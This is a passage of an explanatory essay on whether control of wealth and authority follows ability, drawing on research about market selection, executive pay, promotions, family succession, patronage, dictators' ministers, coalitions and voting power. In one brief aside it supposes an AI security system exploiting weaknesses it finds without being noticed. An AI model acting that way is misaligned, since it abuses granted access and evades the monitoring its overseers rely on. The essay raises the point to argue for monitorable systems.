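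Beygelzimer and colleagues also proved a guarantee that holds even if nobody's beliefs are right. They scored each forecast by its log loss, the logarithm of one over the probability it gave to what happened. Over any number of rounds, the market price's total loss exceeds the best bettor's by at most ln(1/*w*), where *w* is that bettor's starting share of the money. If she starts with 1%, the price's total loss exceeds hers by at most about 4.6.

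These bettors never learn from the price. In practice many people bet only a fraction of the Kelly stake, and Beygelzimer and colleagues showed that someone who stakes half of it bets as if she were staking the full Kelly amount on a belief halfway between her own and the market's. Betting a smaller fraction slows the transfer of wealth. In their simulation of 100 bettors who staked a fifth of the Kelly amount, wealth was still spread much more evenly after 150 rounds than it would have been under Bayes' rule.

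### Patience can beat accuracy

Anna and Ben never spend anything, but real investors do, and an excellent forecaster who spends heavily may end up poorer than a frugal investor with worse forecasts. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're So Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?*, modelled traders who choose how much to consume. They showed that if markets are complete, meaning people can trade claims on every possible outcome, and the economy's total resources stay within fixed limits, only patience and beliefs determine who survives.

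For events like the ones Anna and Ben bet on, with the same chance in every period, each trader has a survival index:

*s* = ln *β* − *D*

Here *β* is the discount factor, the weight a trader gives to next year's consumption relative to this year's, and *D* is the relative entropy of her belief. Any trader whose index is below the highest vanishes, meaning that her consumption falls towards zero. For example, traders who value consumption by its logarithm consume a fraction 1 − *β* of their wealth each year, so ln *β* is the rate at which spending alone would shrink it, and *D* is the further loss from betting on the wrong probabilities. Blume and Easley proved in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (2008) that the index also determines survival for traders with other attitudes to risk.

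Suppose an event has a true chance of 70%. One trader knows this and has a discount factor of 0.95, so her index is ln 0.95, or −0.051. Another believes the chance is 60%, which gives a relative entropy of 0.022, but he has a discount factor of 0.98. His index is −0.020 − 0.022 = −0.042. Because his index is higher, he eventually owns almost all the wealth, and the market price settles permanently at his mistaken 60%. If they start with equal wealth and value consumption by its logarithm, he will typically take about 485 years to become a hundred times as rich as she is.

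The theorem fails when markets are incomplete. Blume and Easley give an example with two traders who can invest in only one asset, which doubles their money every period. One trader knows this, while the other expects their money to triple. The accurate trader has no way to bet against the optimist's forecast, so the optimist never loses money to him. The optimist's mistake only makes him save more, and since both earn the same return, he pulls ahead. They start with equal wealth, but after ten periods the accurate trader has less than 2% of the total. Blume and Easley admit that the example is contrived, but real investors often can't bet on their beliefs either. For example, it is hard to bet against a private company or a neighbour's house that seems overpriced.

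The theorem also fails when growth is unlimited, because attitudes to risk then affect who survives. *Natural Selection in Financial Markets* (Yan, 2008) includes these attitudes in its version of the index and finds that slight differences in preferences could let an investor with wrong beliefs dominate. Even with identical preferences, selection in the paper's calibrated model was extremely slow.

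### How long skill takes to show

A simple calculation shows why selection is slow. Suppose two investors reinvest everything and each has a yearly volatility of 20%, roughly that of a portfolio of shares. Their returns are independent, but one has better judgement and her wealth grows by 2 percentage points a year more on average. If one measures growth in logarithms, the years simply add up. After *T* years her expected lead is *gT*, where *g* is 0.02. The luck in the lead has an SD of *σ*√(2*T*), where *σ* is 0.20 and the 2 is there because both investors have luck. The probability that she is ahead is therefore

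Φ( *g*√*T* / (*σ*√2) )

where Φ gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a given number of SDs. After 25 years this is Φ(0.35), or 64%. After a century it is 76%. Since 95% of a bell curve lies below 1.645 SD, the time she needs for a 95% chance of being ahead is

*T* = 2 × (1.645 × *σ*/*g*)² ≈ 540 years

Doubling the gap in skill cuts the time to a quarter. The time is also shorter when two people own mostly the same shares, because they then have mostly the same luck. If their returns correlate at 0.8, the time falls from 540 years to 108.

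The better investor is much less likely to come first in a large group. Suppose she competes with 999 others who all lack her advantage, again with independent returns. After 25 years she is four or five times as likely as any one of them to be the richest, but her chance is still below half a percent.

Recklessness can even increase a group's total wealth while ruining most of its members. A gamble that multiplies a person's money by 1.6 or by 0.5 with equal chances has an average return of 5%. If a million people each stake everything on it twenty times in a row, with independent outcomes, together they will have about 2.7 times their starting money, but the median gambler will have lost nearly 90%. In the early 1990s, De Long, Shleifer, Summers and Waldmann used this kind of effect to argue that noise traders, who trade on irrelevant information, could hold a growing share of wealth. Blume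 and Easley object that the argument lets the number of traders go to infinity before time does. With any fixed number of traders, each noise trader's share eventually falls to zero, and so does the group's. They are right about the long run, but over a few decades in a country with millions of investors, a small number of lucky gamblers can easily keep the group ahead.

### Traders who bet thousands of times

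Automated traders may not need centuries, because they can make so many bets, but those bets must be independent and each must have its own advantage. Checking the same portfolio every minute doesn't help, since it divides the yearly lead and the yearly luck into smaller pieces that add up to the same totals.

The better investor needs about 540 years because she gets one independent comparison a year. A trader with the same advantage relative to risk on every daily bet would need about two years to make 540 bets. A program that makes a thousand such bets a day would need just over half a trading day.

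In practice the bets are never fully independent. If the better trader's leads on different bets within a year correlate at only 0.01, daily betting takes seven and a half years instead of two, and even an unlimited number of bets a year would take more than five. The trader's advantage also has to be larger than the cost of each trade. A fast program with no real advantage will lose its owner's money quickly, which also moves wealth away from poor judgement.

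Selection can also work through people quitting, as human day traders show. *Learning fast or slow* used the complete transaction data of the Taiwanese stock market from 1992 to 2006 and found evidence that day traders learn about their own ability from their results. Most of them quit relatively quickly. A trader who quits keeps whatever she has left, so a market can replace its traders within a few years without moving most of their wealth to anyone else.

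### Persistent returns in Norway

The 2-point gap in the calculation is only an assumption, but we can compare it with the gaps between real investors. Norway taxes wealth, so the state records what people own as well as what they earn. *Heterogeneity and Persistence in Returns to Wealth* (Fagereng, Guiso and colleagues, 2020) uses these records for the whole population from 2004 to 2015, covering bank deposits, shares, housing, private businesses and debts. The average real return on net worth, weighted by wealth, was 3.8% a year, with a standard deviation of 8.6 points between individuals.

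To separate lasting differences from luck, the study estimated a fixed effect for each person, which is the part of their return that stays the same from year to year after allowing for wealth, types of asset, exposure to market risk and other observable characteristics. These characteristics explained about a third of the variation in returns, and adding the fixed effects raised this to a half. The fixed effects had a standard deviation of about 5 points, so two people picked at random would typically differ by 5 to 6 points. With yearly volatility of 20%, the better investor would need about 70 years to have a 95% chance of being ahead with that gap, instead of 540 years. Someone who earned 5 points more than average every year would have about four times as much as an average investor after 30 years, if both started with the same amount and reinvested everything.

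Not all of this is judgement, because an estimate from eleven years of returns still contains some luck, and people who can bear more risk may earn more for that reason alone. Fagereng and colleagues discuss a Swedish study by Bach, Calvet and Sodini, who attribute most of the higher returns of the rich to compensation for risk. But risk can't explain everything, because lasting differences in returns also appear in insured bank deposits, which carry no risk. The differences are largest in private businesses, where one would expect talent to matter most. This fits the Swedish finding that men with higher test scores earned higher returns on their assets.

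Wealthier people also tend to earn higher returns. The return at the 90th percentile of net worth was 18 percentage points higher than at the 10th, or 10 points after tax. Children's returns resemble their parents', even among people with similar wealth. Some people may therefore earn more year after year because of their connections or access to good investments, without having better judgement.

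Such advantages matter more than ordinary luck in the long run, because they never average out. Suppose that persistent differences in yearly growth have an SD of 5 percentage points. Differences in judgement alone would give an SD of 2 points, and other causes, independent of judgement, would give about 4.6 (the squares of the SDs add). If everyone starts with the same wealth and has a yearly volatility of 20%, judgement and the logarithm of wealth will correlate at about 0.31 after 25 years. The correlation would be 0.78 if judgement caused all of the persistent differences. With the other causes included, it can never exceed 0.4 (the ratio of 2 to 5), however long the market runs.

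### How a simulation made luck win

A well-known simulation in *Talent vs Luck* (Pluchino, Biondo and Rapisarda, 2018) seems to show that talent hardly affects who becomes richest. It gave 1,000 simulated people 10 units of capital each and followed them for 40 years. Talent followed a bell curve with a mean of 0.6 and an SD of 0.1. Lucky and unlucky events moved around at random. When a lucky event hit someone, it doubled their capital with a probability equal to their talent, while an unlucky event always halved it.

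The richest person across 100 runs had 40,960 units and a talent of 0.60, almost exactly average. The winners of the runs had an average talent of about 0.66, and only three had a talent above 0.8. Pluchino and colleagues conclude that luck matters more than talent in reaching great success. The most talented people still did better on average, with about 63 units against 33 for people of average talent.

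The model's rules largely determine this outcome. In the run that the paper describes in detail, a person met an average of 1.35 lucky events and 1.66 unlucky ones in a lifetime. One standard deviation (SD) of extra talent raises the chance of using an opportunity by 10 percentage points, which adds only 0.135 doublings of capital over a career. The SD due to chance is at least 1.6 doublings, even if the events don't cluster. The correlation between talent and the logarithm of final capital is therefore below 0.1, which can be calculated without running the program. The corresponding correlation for earnings in Finland looked closer to 0.4. Talent in the model also doesn't prevent misfortune or create opportunities, whereas in reality a good investor avoids some losses and a good engineer gets more job offers.

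Pluchino and colleagues also treat the bell-shaped distribution of talent among the winners as proof of their conclusion. They argue that the curve should keep rising with talent if talent were the main cause of success. But very talented people are rare, so they would be rare among the winners even if each of them had an excellent chance. To find an individual's chance of winning, we need to divide the winners' curve by the curve for the whole population. With the curve they fitted to 10,000 runs, the chance rises until talent reaches about 0.95, which almost nobody in the model has. Someone with a talent of 0.8 is about three times as likely to come first as someone with 0.6.

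Their model does show that a few large, random shocks can produce enormous inequality among people of similar ability. But how much talent matters in the model depends mainly on how many chances people get. If each life had 25 times as many events and every other rule stayed the same, the correlation between talent and the logarithm of capital could rise from just under 0.1 to about 0.4.

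## Find out who assigns authority, and by what rule

A successful trader gains resources without being appointed, but in companies, armies and governments, people mostly get authority because someone gives it to them. Whoever gives it acts on what they can see and what they want. A board that wants profit will try to hire the best manager it can recognize and afford. A founder may prefer his son, and a dictator may prefer a minister who is unlikely to overthrow him. How closely control follows ability therefore depends on the rule these people use to choose.

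### Large companies bid for the best managers

The economic case for a close link starts with Lucas (1978), in *On the Size Distribution of Business Firms*, who assumed that people differ in managerial talent and worked out how an economy would divide labour and capital among its managers. Gabaix and Landier (2008), in *Why Has CEO Pay Increased So Much?*, sketch a simplified version. A manager with talent *T* and capital *K* produces *T* × *K*^(1−*α*), where *α* lies between 0 and 1, and pays *r* for each unit of capital. She adds capital until another unit earns only what it costs:

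(1 − *α*) × *T* × *K*^(−*α*) = *r*

Her capital is therefore proportional to *T*^(1/*α*). If *α* is 0.5, a manager with twice the talent runs four times as much capital. If *α* is 0.2, so that large firms use capital almost as well as small ones, she runs 32 times as much. Rosen (1982), in *Authority, Control, and the Distribution of Earnings*, reached a similar result from the chain of command. A good decision at the top makes everybody below more productive, so the size of the firm a manager ends up running rises more than proportionately with her ability.

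In the simplified Lucas model, a manager's pay is proportional to the size of her firm. Actual pay rises with roughly the cube root of size, so the head of a firm twice as large earns only about 26% more. Gabaix and Landier therefore take firm sizes as given and ask which manager will run which firm.

Suppose that two companies are worth $100 billion and $10 billion. One manager would add 1% to the value of either company and her rival would add 0.9%. Hiring her instead of him is worth $100 million to the large company but only $10 million to the small one, so the large company outbids the small one. If we rank companies by size and managers by talent, manager *n* ends up at company *n*. The difference in pay between neighbouring managers equals what the slightly better one adds at a company of that size:

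*w*′(*n*) = *C* × *S*(*n*) × *T*′(*n*)

Here *w* is pay, *S* is the size of the company, *T* is talent and *C* is the effect of talent on a company's value. The primes mark the change from one rank to the next.

Gabaix and Landier fitted this equation to large American companies in 2004. Company sizes roughly follow Zipf's law, under which the *n*th largest company is 1/*n* the size of the largest. To match the observed link between size and pay, the talent gaps between neighbouring chief executives in the ranking have to be proportional to *n*^(−1/3). Multiplying each talent gap by company size and adding up the results makes pay proportional to *n*^(−1/3) as well. The best chief executive therefore earns 250^(1/3), or about 6.3, times as much as number 250, and runs a company 250 times as large. If company 250, worth $25 billion, could have the best chief executive for a year at no extra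 cost, its value would rise by only 0.016%, or about $4 million.

If this is right, a negligible advantage in ability can bring a person far more control. But Gabaix and Landier inferred talent from pay rather than measuring it, assuming that boards can recognize talent and bid for it. They reason that if a $25 billion company declines to hire someone who costs $25 million more, she must add less than 0.1% to its value. But the company's decision reflects only what its board believes she would add. Gabaix and Landier accept that true talent surely varies more, because boards see only noisy signals of it.

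Boards could hardly detect such small differences from results. By the formula used for the two investors, with the same 20% yearly volatility, an executive who adds 0.016% a year would need about eight million years to have a 95% chance of being ahead of her rival. Real boards can probably tell good managers from poor ones, but they can't rank the top 250 correctly. This fits the Swedish data, in which abler men ran larger companies but a great many managers with equally good traits never ran one.

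Executive pay has often moved with company size, as the model predicts. Between 1980 and 2003, the value of large American companies and their chief executives' pay both rose about sixfold. Gabaix, Landier and Sauvagnat tested the model on later years in *CEO Pay and Firm Size* and found that company values fell by 17% and executive pay by 28% from 2007 to 2009, then rose by 19% and 22% over the next two years. However, American executives' pay hardly changed between 1936 and 1970, and Japanese companies rose sharply in value in the 1980s without a comparable rise in pay. Gabaix and Landier suggest that Japanese boards, and perhaps American ones before 1970, mostly promoted from within, so companies were not bidding against each other for executives.

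*Does the Market for CEO Talent Explain Controversial CEO Pay Practices?* applied Gabaix and Landier's method and found no evidence that the market for talent explains the overall rise in pay. Even in Gabaix and Landier's model, pay can rise for reasons unrelated to ability. If a tenth of companies decide to pay twice as much as others of their size, competition doubles the pay of every chief executive. High pay at large companies is therefore weak evidence that the most capable people run them.

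### The best seller becomes the manager

Boards at least try to judge how a candidate would do as chief executive. Lower down, companies often promote whoever is best at their current job, though the new job may need quite different skills. In 1969 Laurence Peter and Raymond Hull joked that everyone in a hierarchy keeps rising until they reach a job they can't do, and called this the Peter Principle. Economists use the term for promoting people based on their current performance instead of choosing those who would make the best managers.

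*Promotions and the Peter Principle* (Benson, Li and Shue, 2019) tests that principle with records from 131 American companies. Of the 38,843 sales workers, 1,553 became managers between 2005 and 2011. A worker who sold twice as much as a colleague was 32% more likely to be promoted in a given month, and the top seller in a team was about three times as likely to be promoted as the average worker.

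Benson and colleagues measured how good the new managers were by comparing the same workers' sales under different managers, adjusting for how the whole company was doing each month. Subordinates each sold about 6% less under a manager who had sold twice as much as another before promotion.

This comparison could mislead, because a weak seller who gets promoted probably has some other merit that the company noticed. Benson and colleagues therefore looked at marginal cases, the people a company promoted only because it was filling many posts that month. If a company holds strong and weak sellers to the same standard, the last person it accepts from each group should be about equally good at managing. But marginal managers from the top third of sellers did much worse than those from the bottom third, so the companies had evidently set a lower standard for strong sellers.

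Benson and colleagues also used what they could observe about each worker to predict how well those who stayed in sales would have managed. Teams would have sold about 13% more under the average worker who was passed over than under the managers companies chose, so picking managers at random would have done slightly better than the companies did. Choosing the best candidate in each team would have raised subordinates' sales by about 30%.

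Benson and colleagues do not conclude that the companies were making a mistake. The hope of promotion makes people work harder, and sales figures are hard to fake and leave little room for favouritism. When a company promoted someone who sold less than a teammate, that teammate was 23 percentage points less likely to still be there a year later. Companies also gave less weight to sales where managers led larger teams or workers already earned strong commissions, as expected if they understood the trade-off. But the existing policy is justified only if the extra effort is worth at least the 30% that companies gave up, and nobody has shown that it is.

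In these companies, good sellers got more authority but were worse at using it, so whether authority followed competence depends on the task. A laboratory could make the same mistake with AI if it put the model that is best at choosing experiments in charge of the whole research budget without checking how well it chooses research problems.

### Sons, daughters and outside managers

When a family controls a company, the only candidates to run it may be the family's two or three children. It's hard to tell how much this hurts the company, because families may keep the job in the family when business looks easy and hire an outsider when the company is in trouble. Bennedsen, Nielsen and colleagues (2006), in *Inside the Family Firm*, got round this by using the sex of the departing chief executive's first child, which is essentially random. They studied 5,334 successions in Danish companies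 between 1994 and 2002. A relative took over in 39% of cases if the first child was a boy and in 29.4% if it was a girl.

Around the succession, operating profit as a percentage of assets fell by 0.8 to 1.2 points more at companies where the firstborn child was a son than where it was a daughter. The child's sex affected the choice of successor at only about one company in ten, so the whole difference must come from those companies. Dividing 0.8 by 0.096, the difference in the chance of a family succession, gives an average loss of about 8 points at those companies. Bennedsen and colleagues' most cautious figure is a loss of at least 4 points, which is still large compared with the average company's return of about 6.5%. Simply comparing family successors with outsiders gives a gap of only 1.4 points.

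The loss was especially large in fast-growing industries, in industries with highly skilled workers, and at larger companies. Bennedsen and colleagues found no significant loss where family succession was common.

Bennedsen and colleagues' method works only if the child's sex affects the company solely through the choice of successor. Domnisoru and Miller (2025), in *Planning for Family Succession*, give reasons to doubt this. In Finland, self-employed parents whose first child is a girl end up with about 2.6% more children than those whose first child is a boy, and sons get more experience in the family business. Bennedsen and colleagues checked family size in Denmark and found no difference, but the parents may still have trained sons differently. That could bias the estimate in either direction, because a son who has prepared for the job might do it better, but one who is certain to get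 it might not bother to prepare.

Domnisoru and Miller found that, judged by company results in Finland, chief executives who had taken over from a parent did not systematically do worse than outsiders, but other relatives did. Among the earlier studies they review, one from Norway found that most of the damage came from sons who had never worked outside the family firm, and one from Sweden found no damage. The Danish figure may well be right for the companies the method captures, but it would be a mistake to apply it to family firms in general.

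Inheritance can weaken the link between ability and control even when profits don't fall. The daughters of Finnish chief executives and entrepreneurs are more educated than their brothers and have more experience outside the family firm. Yet when chief executives over 70 leave a family-owned company, a son takes over in 50% of cases and a daughter in 13%.

### Good and bad patrons

Some appointers can choose whomever they like, and many use that freedom to help their friends and relatives. In *The Costs of Patronage*, Xu (2018) studied the governors of British colonies between 1854 and 1966. For much of that period, the minister responsible for the colonies had great discretion over appointments. The minister changed from time to time, so a governor might serve under a relative or an old schoolmate one year and a stranger the next.

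British colonial governors with a connection to the minister were more likely to get a colony with a higher salary. They then granted more tax exemptions, raised less revenue and invested less. These differences in salary and performance disappeared after Britain abolished patronage appointments. Xu could compare the same governor with and without a connection to the minister, so a lack of talent can't be the whole explanation. Governors seem to have made less effort when they were connected.

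Patronage can also favour able people. Voth and Xu studied the British Royal Navy from 1690 to 1849, when senior admirals had wide discretion over promotions. On average, officers with family ties to the naval leadership did better in battle after promotion than officers without them. Some admirals used their discretion to promote talented officers, while others promoted weak relatives.

An admiral probably knew more about his nephew's seamanship than about a stranger's, and he had a strong interest in winning battles. A minister in London had less to lose from poor tax collection on the other side of the world. If that explains the difference, discretion helps able people when the appointer has good private information about them and suffers personally if they fail.

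### Why insecure rulers avoid able ministers

The colonial minister had no reason to fear that a talented governor would take his job, but a dictator often has reason to fear his ministers. In *Dictators and their Viziers* (2011), Egorov and Sonin explained why an able minister may be more dangerous than a mediocre one, even if he is no more ambitious. They present a simple version of the model in *The Political Economics of Non-democracy* (2026).

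A ruler relies on a minister to judge threats such as a planned coup. A proportion *θ* of threats are weak and would fail anyway. The minister always recognizes a strong threat, but he recognizes a weak one only with probability *λ*, his competence, and otherwise mistakes it for a strong one. Whenever he believes a threat is strong, he can stay loyal or accept a bribe *b* to join the plotters. If the threat really is strong, his betrayal brings down the ruler, so he keeps the bribe and nobody is left to punish him. If it is weak, the ruler survives and punishes him, reducing his payoff by *c*.

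He therefore betrays the ruler if the bribe is large enough to cover the risk:

*b* > *c* × (1 − *λ*) × *θ*/(1 − *θ*)

A more competent minister needs a smaller bribe to join the plotters. When he believes they are strong, he is more likely to be right, so changing sides is safer for him.

Suppose 80% of threats are weak, the punishment is equivalent to 10 units of money, and the bribe is equally likely to be any amount from 0 to 25. The ruler can choose between an able minister, who recognizes 90% of weak threats, and a mediocre one, who recognizes half.

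| | Able minister | Mediocre minister |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the plotters are strong when he thinks so | 71% | 33% |
| Smallest bribe that wins him over | 4 | 20 |
| False alarms per 100 threats | 8 | 40 |
| Times the ruler falls per 100 threats | 17 | 4 |

With the able minister, the ruler has 32 fewer false alarms per 100 threats but loses his throne about 13 more times. He should therefore choose the mediocre minister if losing power would be more than two and a half times as bad for him as a false alarm, and for most dictators it would be far worse than that.

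Competence in this model means skill at judging threats, so the argument applies much more to a spy chief than to a dam builder. The trade-off is also weaker where courts can punish a traitor no matter who wins. A company that uses AI systems to guard its computers might face a similar choice, because the system best at finding weaknesses would also be best at judging which ones it could exploit unnoticed. The company might reasonably give more authority to a weaker system that it could monitor.

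In their survey, Egorov and Sonin review evidence from China that fits the theory. Bai and Zhou found that the purges of the Cultural Revolution, from 1966 to 1976, removed the most competent members of the elite and mediocre people replaced them, though Mao might have had reasons for the purges other than the one the theory gives. Mattingly's study of 12,000 appointments in the Chinese army is a better test because it compares periods in which the leadership faced different dangers. When leaders worried more about threats at home than about foreign enemies, they favoured politically loyal officers over those with combat experience.

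The evidence on civilian promotions in China is mixed. Jia, Kudamatsu and Seim argue that after Mao the Communist Party avoided the trade-off between loyalty and competence by moving officials between posts and promoting from within. Shih, Adolph and Liu found that nepotism plays a major role in the party's highest tier. Both could be right if performance matters more in the middle of the hierarchy and connections matter more at the top, where an able rival is most dangerous.

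### What it costs when capital goes to the wrong firms

Banks and officials also assign control when they decide which firms can borrow or get a licence. If they favour the wrong ones, the economy produces less. In the simplified Lucas model with *α* at 0.5, suppose two managers share 100 units of capital and one is twice as talented as the other. Output is highest, at 22.4, if the better manager gets 80 units. It is 5% lower if they get equal amounts. If the worse manager gets the 80, it is still only 20% lower, so an economy can keep going for a long time with the wrong people in charge.

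*Misallocation and Manufacturing TFP in China and India* (Hsieh and Klenow, 2009) estimates how much productivity is lost when capital and labour don't go to the factories where they would earn most. If both could move freely, they would go wherever they earned most, until an extra unit earned about the same everywhere. Large differences in what factories earn per unit of capital and labour therefore suggest that some productive factories can't get enough of either. Hsieh and Klenow calculated that if these differences were as small as in the United States, manufacturing productivity would be 30–50% higher in China and 40–60% higher in India.

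Errors in the data can inflate such estimates. If a factory's accounts overstate its revenue, it will look very productive and short of capital when it is neither. Klenow later corrected for this with Mark Bils and Cian Ruane in *Misallocation or Mismeasurement?* (2021). Their method relies on how a factory's measured revenue changes as it adds inputs. If its revenue per unit of input looks high only because of errors, measured revenue grows less than it would if the figure were accurate. The correction reduced the potential gains by about 20% in India and 60% in the United States.

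### How to tell which rule is at work

Appointers rarely admit to favouring friends or fearing talent, so an observer has to work out the rule from their choices. It helps to ask what would have led to a different choice.

| Rule | Who tends to get the post | What would change the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Matching by ability | The person who looks best suited to the new job, including outsiders | A better candidate applies |
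| Current performance | The top performer one level down | Somebody else has the best figures this year |
| Inheritance | A relative, most often a son | The first child is a girl |
| Patronage | People who share a family, school or past service with the appointer | A new appointer takes over |
| Loyalty | People who are unlikely to betray the ruler successfully | The ruler feels more secure, or fears a foreign enemy more |

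Knowing what kind of person gets the post is not enough to identify the rule, because an admiral's nephew may also be the best officer available, and a top seller may also be a good manager. The change in the last column is better evidence, especially if it has nothing to do with the candidates' ability. For example, if an official's career stalls whenever a particular minister leaves office, the official probably depended on that minister's favour.

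Another good test is to compare the weakest people accepted from different groups, as Benson and colleagues did with strong and weak sellers. If the founder's relatives who barely qualified for senior posts do worse in them than outsiders who barely qualified, the company is probably holding relatives to a lower standard. Comparing the two groups' averages is less informative, because one group may contain more outstanding people.

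Both tests need records of many appointments. With only a few, an observer can still find out what the appointer knew about the candidates and how a bad choice would have affected the appointer. A board that tried out several candidates in the actual job, and whose members would lose their seats if profits fell, had the means and a reason to choose the most competent one. If it chose the founder's son, his family tie is much weaker evidence of favouritism than it would otherwise be.

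## Check whether coalitions can exclude the strongest

An insecure dictator can protect himself from an able minister by appointing a mediocre one. People with no say over appointments can instead combine against a strong rival. Economists have used models to work out when this succeeds. They take each actor's strength as given, whether it comes from soldiers, votes or money, and calculate how much of the prize it brings. They find that an actor would sometimes get more by being weaker.

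### Three weak members against a strong one

In *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (2008), Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin studied groups with no constitution or court to restrain them. Each member has some power, and any coalition with more than half of the total can exclude everyone else. Those who remain divide the resources in proportion to their power, but some of them may then be able to exclude the rest in the same way.

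A ruling coalition must therefore have more power than the people it excludes, and no part of it may be able to take over next. A part can take over only if it has more power than the rest of the coalition and would itself hold together afterwards. If several coalitions meet both conditions, the one with the least total power rules. Its members prefer it because each member's share is their own power divided by the coalition's total power.

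Suppose four people have powers of 3, 4, 5 and 10. A pair with unequal powers can't last, because the stronger partner would remove the weaker. The three weakest people can last as a trio. Any two of them could remove the third, but the weaker of those two would refuse because he knows he would be next. The trio's combined power is 12, which beats the strongest person's 10. The strongest can't form a lasting coalition with one or two of the others, because he is stronger than any two of them combined and would remove them. All four can't rule together either, because the trio would remove him. The trio therefore leaves the strongest with nothing and divides everything among its members, who take 25%, 33% and 42%.

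If he could cut his power to 4.5, he would do much better. The lightest stable coalition would then be him and the people with 3 and 4, and he would receive 4.5/11.5, or 39%. The person with 5 would now be the strongest and get nothing. The table gives the fourth person's share at other levels of power, with the rest still at 3, 4 and 5.

| Fourth person's power | Who rules | His share |
|---|---|---|
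| 0.5 | 3, 4 and 5 | 0 |
| 2 | 2, 3 and 4 | 22% |
| 4.5 | 3, 4 and 4.5 | 39% |
| 6 | 3, 4 and 5 | 0 |
| 10 | 3, 4 and 5 | 0 |
| 13 | 13 alone | 100% |

The jumps depend on everyone knowing everyone's power exactly. In practice nobody could tell a power of 4.9 from one of 5.1, yet in the model the first gets 41% and the second gets nothing. A better reading of the table is that the most dangerous position is to be clearly the strongest without outweighing the others combined.

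Cutting one's own power is also hard, because the others must believe that it won't grow back. A general who disbands a regiment is likely to remember how to command one. *Power Consolidation* (Polborn and Polborn, 2025) cites an extension of the model by Fan (2019) in which people can destroy some of their own power to make their alliances credible.

The strongest member sometimes survives. Polborn and Polborn give the example of a junta whose four members have powers of 20, 11, 7 and 3. The three weaker members have 21 between them, enough to remove the strongest. But the two weakest refuse to join, because once he was gone, the member with 11 would outweigh their combined 10 and remove them both. Any smaller coalition that includes the strongest member also fails, because he would dominate it. All four therefore stay, and the strongest keeps a share of 20/41, or 49%. His survival depends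 as much on how power is divided among his rivals as on his own power.

Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin applied this reasoning to military governments in *Do Juntas Lead to Personal Rule?* (2009). In their model, three officers can share power for a long time because they distrust one another. None of them dares to help remove a colleague, because he couldn't trust the remaining one afterwards.

Among people of almost equal power, the stable group sizes are 3, 7, 15 and so on, each one more than twice the previous size. Groups of four or five fail because three members can remove the rest and form a stable group. In a group of six, the slightly stronger half can remove the other half. A group of seven is stable because removing anyone would take at least four members, and no group of four, five or six would last.

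### When promises bind

All this assumes that nobody can make a binding promise. A court that reliably enforced contracts could make the strongest of the three people less secure, because the people with 3 and 4 could then safely agree to exclude the person with 5 and take 43% and 57% instead of 25% and 33%.

But binding contracts can also help the strongest person, especially if people can bargain over the shares. The person with 10 needs only one partner, whereas the other three must all stay together to beat him. He could offer the person with 3, who gets 25% in the trio, a contract for 30% and keep 70% himself. The person with 4 might then offer to accept less, or the other two in the trio might offer the person with 3 a better deal. This bargaining has no natural end, because for every division, some winning coalition could agree on another that all its members prefer. Still, the person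 with 10 now has a good chance of being in the winning coalition.

An experiment in *Too Big to Prevail* (2021) tested what happens when people form a coalition first and divide the prize later. A strong partner can then demand a larger share than he originally agreed to, so others have reason to avoid him. The results confirmed that strength could become a disadvantage in this setting.

Dictators have the same difficulty when they offer rivals a share of power. Meng, Paine and Powell (2023) argue that such a deal shares power only if it also shifts power, so that the ruler would be worse off for breaking it. The ruler might give others control of the agenda or strengthen a third party who can enforce the deal. Where institutions are weak, these concessions are also hard to make credible, but a deal can still hold if the rivals have their own armed force.

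### Forty-nine votes can be worth as little as one

Voting rules are a common kind of binding agreement, since the losers usually accept the result. But a party's influence can differ greatly from its share of the votes. Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik proposed a way to measure this influence in 1954. In their method, parties join a proposal one at a time until it has the number of votes it needs to pass, called the quota. The party whose votes meet the quota is pivotal. A party's Shapley–Shubik index is the fraction of all possible joining orders in which it is pivotal.

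Take three parties with 50, 49 and 1 votes and a quota of 51. They can join in six orders.

| Order of joining | Votes after each party joins | Pivotal party |
|---|---|---|
| 50, 49, 1 | 50, 99, 100 | 49 |
| 50, 1, 49 | 50, 51, 100 | 1 |
| 49, 50, 1 | 49, 99, 100 | 50 |
| 49, 1, 50 | 49, 50, 100 | 50 |
| 1, 50, 49 | 1, 51, 100 | 50 |
| 1, 49, 50 | 1, 50, 100 | 50 |

The largest party is pivotal in four of the six orders and each of the others in one, so the indices are 4/6, 1/6 and 1/6. The party with 49 votes has no more voting power than the party with one, because either can form a majority with the largest party, but the two together are one vote short.

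A single vote can change this. If the largest party loses one vote to the smallest, the weights become 49, 49 and 2. Any two parties can then pass a proposal, so each has an index of 1/3. If the largest party instead wins one vote from the second, it has 51 votes and an index of 1, three times its index with 49.

From 1958, France, West Germany and Italy each had four votes in the council of the European Economic Community, Belgium and the Netherlands each had two, and Luxembourg had one. A qualified majority needed 12 of the 17 votes. Luxembourg's vote could change the result only if the other countries cast exactly 11 votes in favour, which was impossible because each of them had an even number, so Luxembourg's power index was zero.

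The index also gives a rough estimate of how bargaining turns out among the people with 3, 4, 5 and 10 units. A majority of their 22 units is 12. The strongest is pivotal when he comes second or third in the order, which happens half the time, so his index is 1/2, although he gets nothing when promises can't bind. The others have 1/6 each.

The index treats all orders as equally likely, which poorly describes a parliament where the far left and the far right never vote together. Being pivotal also doesn't guarantee a party an equal share of what the government controls. The sociologist William Gamson predicted in 1961 that coalition partners would divide the rewards in proportion to the resources they brought in, and political scientists have repeatedly found that governing parties divide ministries roughly in proportion to their seats. A one-seat party might get a little more than that,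 but a 50-seat partner will not give it half the cabinet. Small parties seem to gain more from being able to choose their partner than from the number of ministries they get. The party with 49 seats may still end up in opposition with no ministries.

### Why the poorer side may catch up

When people fight, the stronger side may lose, or may win only part of the prize. Economists describe this with a contest success function, a formula that turns the rivals' efforts into their chances of winning or their shares of the prize. In the version that Gordon Tullock introduced, side 1's chance or share is

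*p*₁ = *F*₁^*m* / (*F*₁^*m* + *F*₂^*m*)

Here *F*₁ and *F*₂ are the resources the two sides spend on fighting, and *m* is the decisiveness of the conflict. If side 1 spends twice as much as side 2, it gets two thirds when *m* is 1 and 97% when *m* is 5. As *m* grows without limit, the larger force becomes certain to win, which is what the model of ruling coalitions assumes.

Hirshleifer (1991), in *The Paradox of Power*, used this function to explain why poorer contenders often gain on richer ones. Heley (2022), in *The Paradox of Power*, restates the equations. Each side divides its resources between production and fighting. Everything that either side produces goes into a common pool, and the fight determines how they divide it. In the simplest case, one unit of productive effort yields one unit of output. If the two sides start with 100 units between them, side 1 ends with

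*I*₁ = *p*₁ × (100 − *F*₁ − *F*₂)

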